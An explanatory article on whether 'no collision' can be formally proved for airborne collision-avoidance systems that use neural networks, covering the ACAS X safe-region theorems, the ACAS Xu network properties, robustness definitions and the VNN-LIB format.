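# Can "no collision" be proved for air traffic systems that contain neural networks?

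## What a formal proof is, and what a neural network changes

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to manoeuvre when a collision threatens. Engineers have proved mathematically that certain rules for choosing the manoeuvre keep two aircraft apart, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. In research prototypes built since the mid-2010s, a neural network chooses the manoeuvre instead. The question is whether anyone can give the same kind of proof for an aircraft that follows the network's instructions.

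### The last layer of protection

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) groups the protections against collisions between aircraft into three layers. The first is airspace design and flight planning, which, for example, puts eastbound aircraft at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is air traffic control, in which controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart by giving instructions to pilots. The third is the onboard collision avoidance system, which operates mainly in the final minute before an impending collision. According to the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, the onboard system acts only if the controller and the warning systems on the ground have failed. On today's large airliners, the onboard system is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System.

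Most of the proof work concerns this last layer because its task is simpler. A controller handles many aircraft at once and has to weigh safety against delay, runway order and weather. An on-board system usually faces one other aircraft, the intruder, and chooses from a short fixed list of instructions, called advisories. It also has a single event to prevent, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This event depends only on the aircraft's positions, so a simulator or a proof can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore the shapes of wings and tails, which affect whether two aircraft touch. The 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues estimates that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions are also real collisions. In this field "no collision" nearly always means "no near mid-air collision", which is the stricter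 requirement.

### The parts of a proof

A formal proof needs an exact statement of what must hold (the specification), a model of the system and its surroundings, and a chain of reasoning that a machine can check. In the usual setup, described in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), an engineer supplies a model of the system S, a model of the environment E and a property Φ, and a program determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If S does not satisfy Φ, the program usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. If S does satisfy Φ, some tools also produce a certificate of correctness.

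For two aircraft the specification is short. Write h(t) for their difference in altitude at time t and r(t) for the horizontal distance between them. Then for every starting situation in a given set, every behaviour that the model allows and every later time t,

|h(t)| ≥ 100 ft or r(t) ≥ 500 ft.

Most of the difficulty lies in the words "given set" and "allows". Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that issues climb and descend advisories. Their model limits how hard each aircraft may accelerate. A pilot who receives "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" accelerates upward at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared until the aircraft reaches that rate. The intruder changes its vertical speed at no more than an eighth of gravity. A proof that rests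 on this model holds only for pilots and intruders who stay within those limits.

Two accidents show how much a proof can leave out. Both could have happened even if TCAS advisories had been correctly proved safe. Katz and colleagues recount that in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an instruction from the ground that contradicted their TCAS advisory. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington at about 300 feet. The airliner's crew received only the spoken warning "Traffic, traffic" because TCAS suppresses manoeuvre advisories below 900 feet in a descent to prevent nuisance alerts, according to the 2026 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

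Engineers call the program that does the reasoning a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may create extra work by giving no answer about a true property, but an unsound one may lead engineers to trust an unsafe system. A program can be unsound even when the algorithm it implements is sound. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the first verifiers that could handle a collision-avoidance network. The verifier used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and the paper acknowledges that rounding errors could make it unsound.

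### Why testing is not enough

Engineers normally validate a collision-avoidance system by simulating encounters, often millions of them, and then flying it. But failures are rare, so an unsafe system can pass many tests. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Being 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a billion therefore requires about three billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli made the general argument at NASA decades ago in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which found that classical statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for software on which lives depend.

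Simulation tests are still useful because they estimate how often collisions would occur, which a proof does not. They draw encounters from a statistical model of real traffic that analysts fit to radar tracks. A proof covers every case its model allows, including those between test points, so a single allowed encounter in which the aircraft collide refutes "no collision", however improbable it is.

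### A neural network as a formula

Once training is over, a neural network of the kind at issue here is a formula with fixed numbers in it. It consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, x), so a unit passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The Reluplex paper contains an example small enough to check by hand, with one input, two hidden units and one output:

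f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

If x is zero or positive, the first term is x and the second is 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is −x, so the output is −(−x), which is x. The output therefore equals the input for every real number. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show how tests can mislead:

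g(x) = 100 · [max(0, x − 0.40) − 2 · max(0, x − 0.41) + max(0, x − 0.42)].

Testing g at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on gives zero every time, yet g climbs to 1 at x = 0.41 and is back at zero by 0.42. The three units switch on at 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and g is a straight line between those points, so checking the ends of each line is enough to find the spike. A large ReLU network is also linear as long as no unit switches on or off, and standard methods can then settle a question about it. But the number of on-off patterns grows with the number of units, up to 2ⁿ for n units. The networks in the Reluplex experiments have 300 units each, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so a usable verifier must reach an answer by checking only a tiny fraction of them.

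*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* rightly says that neural networks "are not black boxes", and the Reluplex paper is also right that the structure of large networks is incomprehensible to humans. A network lacks a human-written design whose parts have stated purposes. TCAS has one. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Then it picks the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. Real TCAS logic surrounds these steps with many special rules, and small changes to it have effects that are hard to foresee. A human-written design therefore does not guarantee an easy proof, but it does let an engineer ask what each rule is for.

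A proof about a neural network cannot proceed part by part, following a design, but has to work from the weights themselves. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, removed the weakest connections from a collision-avoidance network a few at a time, retraining as they went. The resulting changes in its advisories were scattered over the whole range of encounters, because a weight in an early layer influences everything after it.

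### ACAS X and the tables that became networks

The neural networks were developed to solve a storage problem. TCAS was hard to adapt to denser traffic and new kinds of aircraft, and in the early 2010s the FAA began supporting a successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a large table of numbers. Its designers divide the possible encounters into a grid of states. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to each alert or change of direction, and they estimate how likely each aircraft is to move in each possible way. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of collision to compute the expected future penalty for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up its current state and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

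ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa serves large crewed aircraft and gives vertical advisories. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also tell them to turn, ACAS sXu is for small drones, and ACAS Xr, for helicopters, is still in development. The table behind ACAS Xu's turn advisories is hard to store because it has seven input variables. According to Julian and colleagues, the full version took up hundreds of gigabytes. After thinning by a factor of 180, it still held 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which need more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something under 120 megabytes that could run on existing ones.

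Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of states. A ReLU network with about 600,000 weights took 2.4 megabytes and differed in 2 per cent, but it was fifty times slower than the table. The team therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which matched the table's computing time. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the table had 1.472 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, and the first set of small networks had 1.846. Two rounds of changes to the training reduced the networks' rate to 1.451. That is about 20 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, which is fairer to call a tie than an improvement.

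The table itself fails in more than a thousand of the ten million encounters. Katz and colleagues show that in some states just before a collision, neither climbing nor descending helps, and the optimal table issues no advisory. An unconditional claim of "no collision" is therefore false for both the table and the network. A provable version has to cover only encounters that begin while escape is still possible.

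None of these networks has gone beyond research. The table-based ACAS Xa has had a finished standard since 2018. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large turbine aeroplanes carry it in place of TCAS, but does not extend to unmanned aircraft. The NTSB found that no operational ACAS Xa had yet entered service.

### Three questions in one

Proving "no collision" with a network on board first requires stating the property exactly. This is easy for two aircraft with known positions, as the formula above shows, but not for a network that interprets camera images. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from everything around it.

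Then someone has to prove the property for the network in its surroundings. Early proofs covered only the network. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that one of the 45 networks advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. This is an open-loop property, meaning that it relates inputs to outputs at a single instant, and Julian and Kochenderfer regard such properties as sanity checks. "No collision" is a closed-loop property because each advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the network's next input. It has to hold over the whole sequence until the aircraft have passed each other.

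A network's advisories can look correct when plotted and still fail formal verification. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes networks trained on a simplified vertical table. Plots of their advisories closely resembled the original, but 42,032 Reluplex queries turned up 3,957 counterexamples, inputs at which a network issued an advisory that might leave no escape although another advisory would have preserved one.

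A proof may still not hold for the system as built, because rounding in the verifier and the software and sensors on the aircraft can all introduce differences from the mathematics. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that the networks they verified receive the exact state of the encounter, whereas the ACAS X tables use a probability distribution over possible states because no sensor is perfect. A proof that assumes exact inputs does not by itself cover an aircraft that has only estimates.

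## What has been proved about collision avoidance without learning

The main proof about a real collision-avoidance system concerns ACAS X with its original tables. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory worked on the proof for the FAA while the system was still in development. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the method and the results for ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft.

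The table was too large to prove safe directly, and an unconditional claim of safety would have been false, so the team worked out a safe region for each advisory. This is the set of situations from which a pilot who follows the advisory is certain to avoid a near mid-air collision. The region depends on how the aircraft can move and not on the table, so it stays the same when the designers change the table. After proving the regions correct, the team could look up the table's advisory in each state and check whether the state lay in that advisory's safe region.

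### A climb worked by hand

Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one of them (the "own aircraft") is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upward with at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. At a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches 25 feet per second in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet in that time. To be 100 feet above the other aircraft, it must climb another 61 feet, which takes a little over 2.4 seconds. The climb must therefore begin at least 5.6 seconds before the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet.

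It is enough to check this one path, because it is the weakest climb that still counts as following the advisory. Every other permitted path lies above it. Write t for the time left until horizontal separation is lost, h for the intruder's height above the own aircraft, v for the own aircraft's present vertical speed, v₁ for the advised speed and a for the acceleration. If the intruder is in level flight and the own aircraft reaches v₁ before time t, the climb is safe when

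h < v₁·t − (v₁ − v)² / 2a − 100 ft.

The first two terms on the right are the height the own aircraft gains by time t. Setting h and v to zero gives 5.6 seconds again. The full region has more pieces because an aircraft that is descending when the advisory arrives keeps descending at first and could hit something below it.

Pilots also need time to react. The ACAS X design allows five seconds for a first advisory and three for a strengthened one. If the aircraft stays level for those five seconds, the advisory has to come 10.6 seconds before the potential collision. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the two aircraft are then about 9,000 feet apart.

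But the aircraft may accelerate in the wrong direction before the pilot reacts. In their comparison with the table, Jeannin and colleagues allow for this at up to a third of gravity during a three-second delay. In the example, the aircraft would then be 48 feet lower and sinking at 32 feet per second when the pilot begins the climb, and it would take about 17 seconds in all to get 100 feet above the intruder. Much of what a worst-case proof requires comes from allowances of this kind.

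### From a formula to a theorem

Advisories change in jumps, while the aircraft move continuously. Engineers call a system that mixes the two a hybrid system. Jeannin and colleagues described theirs in differential dynamic logic, a language for exact statements about programs that may contain differential equations. Simplified, their theorem is

safe → [(advise; respond; fly)*] (|r| > 500 ft or |h| > 100 ft).

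The word "safe" stands for the condition that the aircraft start inside the safe region of the first advisory. In the "advise" step the system either keeps the current advisory or picks any other whose safe region contains the present state. In the "respond" step the pilot picks an acceleration. In the "fly" step the aircraft move according to

r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a,

where r_v is the closing speed and the dash marks a rate of change. This step can last any length of time, as long as the pilot has reached the advised speed or is accelerating towards it hard enough. The star allows any number of rounds. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the formula covers every compliant pilot and every sequence of advisories that respects the regions.

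The proof is an induction over the rounds. Two aircraft in the safe region are not in a near mid-air collision, and they remain in the region after each round, whatever the system and the pilot do within the rules. A person had to find the region, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, then verified the proof.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, report that most of the work went into arithmetic. The formulas contain up to 18 variables, and the general algorithm for deciding whether statements about real numbers are true becomes very slow with that many, so the team first simplified the formulas by hand. The prover passed the remaining arithmetic to the commercial program Mathematica, so trusting the theorem requires trusting Mathematica.

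The model also counts giving no advisory as advice. ACAS X may withhold an advisory only if at least one will still be safe a second later, even if the pilot manoeuvres in the meantime.

### The comparison with the real table

The table's grid combines 45 relative altitudes, 101 horizontal distances and several other quantities into 648,591,384,375 states. With the safe regions, checking each state means evaluating a few inequalities instead of simulating the flights that could follow from it. The comparison in the 2016 paper still took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

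In the 2015 results, with a three-second pilot delay, the table's advice fell outside its safe region in 15.2 billion states (2.3 per cent of the total) where another advisory would have been inside. The other 97.7 per cent include the states where every advisory falls outside, so they are not all proved safe.

One of the failures can be checked by hand. The own aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If both continued, they would cross in altitude and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The own aircraft levels off after gaining another 155 feet, the intruder keeps descending, and 22 seconds after the advisory they pass with 67 feet between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to the table's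 poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving it.

The designers objected that most of the billions of failures were false alarms. The first theorem requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it for ever, whereas ACAS X often deliberately begins with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it later. Pilots who hear too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting them, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts in the United States occurred during normal operations.

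In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues proved a second set of regions, in which an advisory is "safeable", meaning that it is safe or that a later advisory can still correct it. This reduced the number of failures to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, or at most 0.14 per cent of all states. These failures are more serious because each may leave no later advisory that can prevent a collision. In one of them, the own aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute below an intruder that is descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent advisory that could follow is 2,500 feet per minute, which is still slower than the intruder, and by then it is too late to climb. An immediate climb advisory would have resolved the encounter.

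Even these numbers do not count collisions, because the regions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and an advisory outside its region may still work. The theorem gives no guarantee in a further 11 to 14 billion states, where no advisory could be proved safeable.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the regions for every point in space, but they checked the table only at its grid points. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between these points, and the advisory that scores best in the middle of a grid cell may not be best at any of its corners. For this reason they call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the table's scores in flight, for example near the ground.

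### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem's guarantee applies only if the pilot follows the advisory in time. In the climb example, if the advisory comes just early enough for a pilot who reacts within five seconds, each further second of delay reduces the vertical separation by 25 feet. A pilot who reacts after seven seconds therefore passes the intruder with 50 feet of vertical separation, which is a near mid-air collision. The theorem does not cover a pilot who follows a contradictory instruction from the ground, as happened at Überlingen.

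The proof also needs limits on acceleration: a minimum for the pilot's response and a maximum for what the aircraft may do before the pilot responds. If the maximum is too low, real flights will exceed it and the guarantee will no longer hold, but a high maximum means the proof has to cover manoeuvres that hardly any pilot would make. With a five-second delay, raising the permitted acceleration from almost zero to half of gravity, and loosening a related limit in step, increased the number of safeable failures for the same table from 32 million to 899 million.

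The theorem assumes exact surveillance. If the intruder in the example is really 40 feet higher than the sensors report, the climb that should have given 100 feet of separation gives 60. One could allow for a known maximum error by requiring the inequality to hold for every position within that error, though alerts would come earlier. Jeannin and colleagues left sensor error to future work. ACAS X does account for sensor error, but the theorem does not cover that part of the system.

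The proof assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the own aircraft does not turn. The stated justification is that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. The assumption is weakest in an emergency, when the other pilot has probably seen the danger too and may react. An intruder that accelerates upward at an eighth of gravity, the limit in the VerticalCAS model, gains 62 feet in 5.6 seconds and cuts the separation in the example from 100 feet to 38. The proof also excludes intruders that carry their own collision-avoidance system and respond to its advisories.

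Finally, the model includes only one intruder. If a second aircraft is above, a climb that avoids the first may lead into the second. Separate proofs for each intruder rule this out only if the same advisory is safe against both. ACAS X has a special level-off advisory for such cases, which the model leaves out.

Earlier proofs had relaxed some of these assumptions, but for manoeuvres that researchers had designed themselves. In 2009 Platzer and Clarke verified a roundabout manoeuvre with curved flight paths, in which aircraft on conflicting courses turn onto a common circle, fly round it in the same direction and leave when their way is clear. In 2013 Loos, Renshaw and Platzer proved separation for distributed controllers, in which each aircraft decides for itself. Their proof covers any number of aircraft and allows new ones to arrive during a manoeuvre. Researchers who design a manoeuvre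 can choose one whose proof is manageable, but the ACAS X team had to work with a table that an optimiser had produced for other purposes. Someone verifying a neural network is in much the same position.

### Treating the intruder as an opponent

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It models the encounter as a two-player game in differential game logic, which extends the earlier logic by assigning each choice to one of the players. Although real intruders do not try to collide, a confused pilot can make the same moves as a hostile one. Proving safety therefore requires finding a strategy for the own aircraft that avoids a collision whatever the intruder may do.

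If the intruder can accelerate vertically by at most c in either direction, the own aircraft must be able to accelerate by at least g/4 + c, since no strategy is certain to work against a more agile intruder. The winning strategy is to accelerate at g/4 + c until the aircraft are separating vertically at the advised speed, and then to continue at c. This works however often the intruder changes its acceleration, and the own aircraft doesn't need to detect the changes. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. The vertical distance grows at least as fast as it would with an intruder in steady flight, so the earlier safe region still applies.

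The strategy is demanding for the pilot. If c is an eighth of gravity and the intruder in the climb example follows the own aircraft upward, then after 5.6 seconds the intruder is climbing at 22 feet per second and the own aircraft has to be climbing at 47, or about 2,800 feet per minute. The strongest climb advisory in ACAS X requires at least 2,500 feet per minute, and the pilot in the example has been told to climb at only 1,500.

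The game theorem assumes less about the intruder than the earlier theorem but more about the pilot, so it does not simply replace the earlier result. The earlier theorem covers every pilot who obeys the advisory, however minimally, while the game theorem guarantees only that a good enough response exists.

A separate model lets the intruder change the closing speed, up to a fixed maximum, but not turn round and chase the other aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues left it to future work to combine horizontal manoeuvres with follow-up advisories. The proofs grow quickly as the models become more realistic. The proof for the simplest model took 163 steps and was checked in 18 seconds. The proof for the model with follow-up advisories and a vertically manoeuvring intruder took 2,782 steps and was checked in 23 minutes.

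### The statistical case for ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X relied mainly on simulation, not on these theorems, to show that it was good enough. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds over fifteen months in which the team adjusted the penalties for collisions and alerts, recomputed the table and simulated it. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The team estimated it from millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar data. The simulations included sensor noise and a standard model of how pilots respond, both of which the theorem idealises. The risk ratio was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X.

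About 8 of those 15 are "induced", meaning they would not have happened if the system had issued no advisory. The "do not climb" example above is one. An average can hide such cases, because a table that creates a few new collisions while preventing many more still has a good risk ratio. The comparison with the safe regions is better at finding them because it checks every listed state, however rare. But it also produces millions of cases that may never occur in traffic, or that a later advisory would resolve.

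The ACAS X team had already found one of the "do not climb" failures through its own simulations when Jeannin and colleagues reported it. The team used other counterexamples from the comparison as new test encounters.

The conventional standard that a network has to match is therefore a conditional theorem plus statistics, not an unconditional proof that aircraft never collide. On the statistics, the compressed networks for ACAS Xu have already matched their table in simulation. The theorem's safe regions can be reused for a network as a control envelope, the set of advisories proved safe in each state, because they do not depend on whether a table or a network gives the advice.

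## Stating a property of a neural network

To check a network against safe regions like those for ACAS X, an engineer first has to turn them into a statement about the network's inputs and outputs. Most verifiers accept statements of one form. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y,

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is usually a few linear inequalities between outputs. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the own aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so "the advisory is not clear of conflict" means that some other score is lower than the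 one for clear of conflict.

A counterexample to such a property is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues published ten properties of this kind with Reluplex. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, attribute nine of them to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Three of the ten are:

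- Property 1: if the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500.
- Property 3: if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead and heading almost directly towards the own aircraft, and both aircraft are fast (at least 980 feet per second for the own aircraft and 960 for the intruder), the network does not advise clear of conflict.
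- Property 5: if the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, within given ranges of angle and speed, the network advises a strong right turn.

These properties are still a standard test for verifiers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the field's annual contest checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 questions. The leading verifiers now settle many of them in about two seconds.

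None of the ten properties means "no collision". In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, which no turn can prevent. In property 5, they are already closer than 500 feet. A network can satisfy both properties even if it steered the aircraft into these situations. The boxes are also small, and the one for property 3 takes up about one forty-millionth of the networks' input range.

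A violation need not be dangerous either. Property 2 covers the same encounters as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" not get the worst score of the five advisories. Reluplex found counterexamples in most of the networks it tested. In each counterexample, the network ranks every turn above flying straight on, although the intruder is slow and about ten miles away, so the result is a nuisance alert. People chose the ten properties by hand as examples of sensible behaviour, and nobody has shown that satisfying all ten guarantees safety.

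### Deriving the property from flight dynamics

In 2019 Julian and colleagues derived the networks' properties from the equations of flight instead. Their networks approximate the table of VerticalCAS, the simplified climb-and-descend system. Each of the nine networks covers one previous advisory and has 270 ReLU units.

They started from the safeable regions of the ACAS X proof, in which an advisory is either safe or open to correction later. To find the region for one advisory, they take the two most extreme flights that comply with it until the system can issue its next advisory, one second later. From there they try the strongest climb and the strongest descent that the system could order. If either prevents a near mid-air collision, the state is safeable. Write U(a) for the states in which advisory a is not safeable. The property is then

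for every state s that is in U(a) but outside U(b) for some other advisory b, the network does not issue a.

The condition on b excludes states in which every advisory fails, since no network could do better there. If the property holds for every advisory, an encounter that starts in a safeable state stays in safeable states from one second to the next. It follows that no near mid-air collision occurs, provided that the pilot and the intruder behave as assumed in the model, which left out pilot delay.

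Reluplex accepts only linear inequalities, but the edges of these regions are partly curved, because an aircraft with constant acceleration follows a parabola. Julian and colleagues replaced the curves with straight segments. They also divided the own aircraft's vertical speed into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second and assumed the worst speed in each. The networks receive the time until horizontal separation is lost but not the closing speed, so their input doesn't determine how long the aircraft will stay within 500 feet of each other. The team therefore assumed the worst case, that the aircraft never separate again.

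This produced the 42,032 Reluplex queries and 3,957 counterexamples mentioned earlier. In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict". In a separate experiment, the team varied the length of the straight segments from two seconds to an eighth of a second and found 1,476 counterexamples at every length, so the segments did not cause the counterexamples.

But many of the other counterexamples came from the property itself. In the climb example, two aircraft are level at the same altitude and the climb has to begin at least 5.6 seconds ahead. A descent at the same rate has the same deadline. Suppose these are the only two advisories and there is no later correction. At the deadline, only the descent works if the intruder is one foot higher, and only the climb works if it is one foot lower. A network that satisfies the property must therefore switch advisories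 at exactly equal altitude. A trained network only approximates the table it was trained on, so its switching point will be slightly off and the verifier will report a counterexample.

One second earlier, both advisories work for any intruder within about 25 feet of the own aircraft's altitude, and the network can switch anywhere in that band. Julian and colleagues proposed a relaxed version, "safeable2", which guarantees safety only from states in which at least two advisories are safeable. The network then never has to switch at a single point, but the guarantee covers fewer encounters.

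### Robustness, and properties that compare two runs

Where no equations of this kind exist, engineers mostly fall back on local robustness. For a chosen input x₀ and a perturbation radius ε, it requires that

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the network makes the same decision at x as at x₀.

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the largest change to any single input value. For networks that output a quantity instead of a decision, Cordeiro and colleagues give a version in which the output may change by at most a small δ. Neither version requires the output at x₀ to be correct, so a network can be robust and still give a wrong output.

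Local robustness fits the standard form. An engineer runs the network once on x₀ and notes the decision, and from then on it is a constant. The verifier has to consider only one run of the network, on the unknown input x. Three other common properties relate two runs:

- Monotonicity: if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). An estimate of traffic density, for instance, should not fall when the number of aircraft rises.
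- Global robustness: for every pair x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, the network makes the same decision at both.
- Equivalence of two networks f and g: for every x in X, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ, or f and g make the same decision.

Engineers can avoid the second run by fixing one of the two inputs. The competition includes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. In their monotonicity properties, the readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent from one given point, so the output is again compared with a constant, but the result holds only around that point.

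Global robustness is also hard to define. Any classifier with more than one possible answer has a boundary between answers, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Taken literally, the property is therefore false for every useful classifier. Earlier work excluded inputs with low confidence, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the network's output scores. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found even this too strict, because it forbids a small change from turning a high-confidence answer into a different, low-confidence one. Their version requires the answers to agree only when confidence is high for both inputs. They argue that this is still meaningful where a person reviews the low-confidence answers.

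Checking two runs is harder than checking one, partly because pairing two copies of a network squares the number of possible on-off patterns. The verifier must also keep track of how the two runs are related. Suppose f(x) = x, and two inputs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.01. The outputs then also differ by at most 0.01. But a verifier that bounds each run separately can show only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, which allows a difference of 1. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by calculating bounds on the difference itself, layer by layer. Their tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLU units, compared with 15 for the previous best method for confidence-based global robustness and thousands for local robustness verifiers.

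### A common format

Most verifiers read properties in a text format called VNN-LIB. The network itself is in a separate file, in the ONNX format that machine-learning tools use to exchange models. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, not the property, so the writer has to negate the property first. In version 1.0, some of the lines for property 3 look like this, with rounded numbers:

```
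(assert (>= X_0 -0.3035))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.2986))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
```

X_0 is the distance to the intruder, Y_0 is the score for clear of conflict, and Y_1 and Y_2 are the scores for two of the turns. The first two lines give the range from 1,500 to 1,800 feet in rescaled units, because the networks take rescaled inputs. A mistake in the rescaling or the negation can leave the engineer with a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, if someone swaps the two limits, no input satisfies both, and a verifier will correctly report that there is no counterexample. Such mistakes are harder to spot in long files. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

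Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network with one input and one output, so it could not express a property that compares two runs. Engineers got round this by merging two networks, or two copies of one, into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verifier then checks a different file from the one used in operation. Contributors to the competition worked around other gaps in similar ways. One team added connections that copy a network's input into its output so that it could compare the output with a linear function of the input.

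The format also had no exact definition of its grammar or meaning, and developers of verifiers had implemented incompatible variants. Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of version 2.0, announced its release on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. The paper by Roy and colleagues on its theory followed in May 2026. The new version has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each file means, which the team also wrote out in the proof assistant Agda. A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values inside a network. It can specify that two declarations refer to the same network, which is needed to express monotonicity, or to networks with the same structure but different weights, which helps verifiers reuse results from one for the other. The file also specifies the type of number, so an engineer who lets the verifier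 ignore rounding has to do so explicitly.

### The 2026 tests on ACAS Xu

The 2026 competition used the new format for two sets of 50 questions about ACAS Xu networks. The first set tests monotonicity by comparing two runs of one network, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order. The second set compares two networks with the same structure but different weights, and a counterexample is an input on which their outputs differ by more than the property allows. The report by Ladner and colleagues gives the results but not the input ranges or tolerances, which limits what readers can conclude.

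Four of the verifiers refuted all 50 monotonicity properties and a fifth refuted 47, so the counterexamples were not hard to find. The refutations show that engineers cannot assume these networks' scores change monotonically with their inputs, but they are not evidence of 50 dangerous advisories. Nobody designed ACAS Xu to be monotonic, and for some inputs it cannot be. The direction of the intruder is an angle, and the two ends of its range, −π and π, are the same direction. A score that never falls between them and has the same value at both must be constant. Monotonicity makes more sense for distance, since the penalty for ignoring an intruder should fall as the intruder gets further away. But where the original table is nearly flat, a network that approximates it will have small ripples, and a single ripple breaks the property unless the property includes a tolerance.

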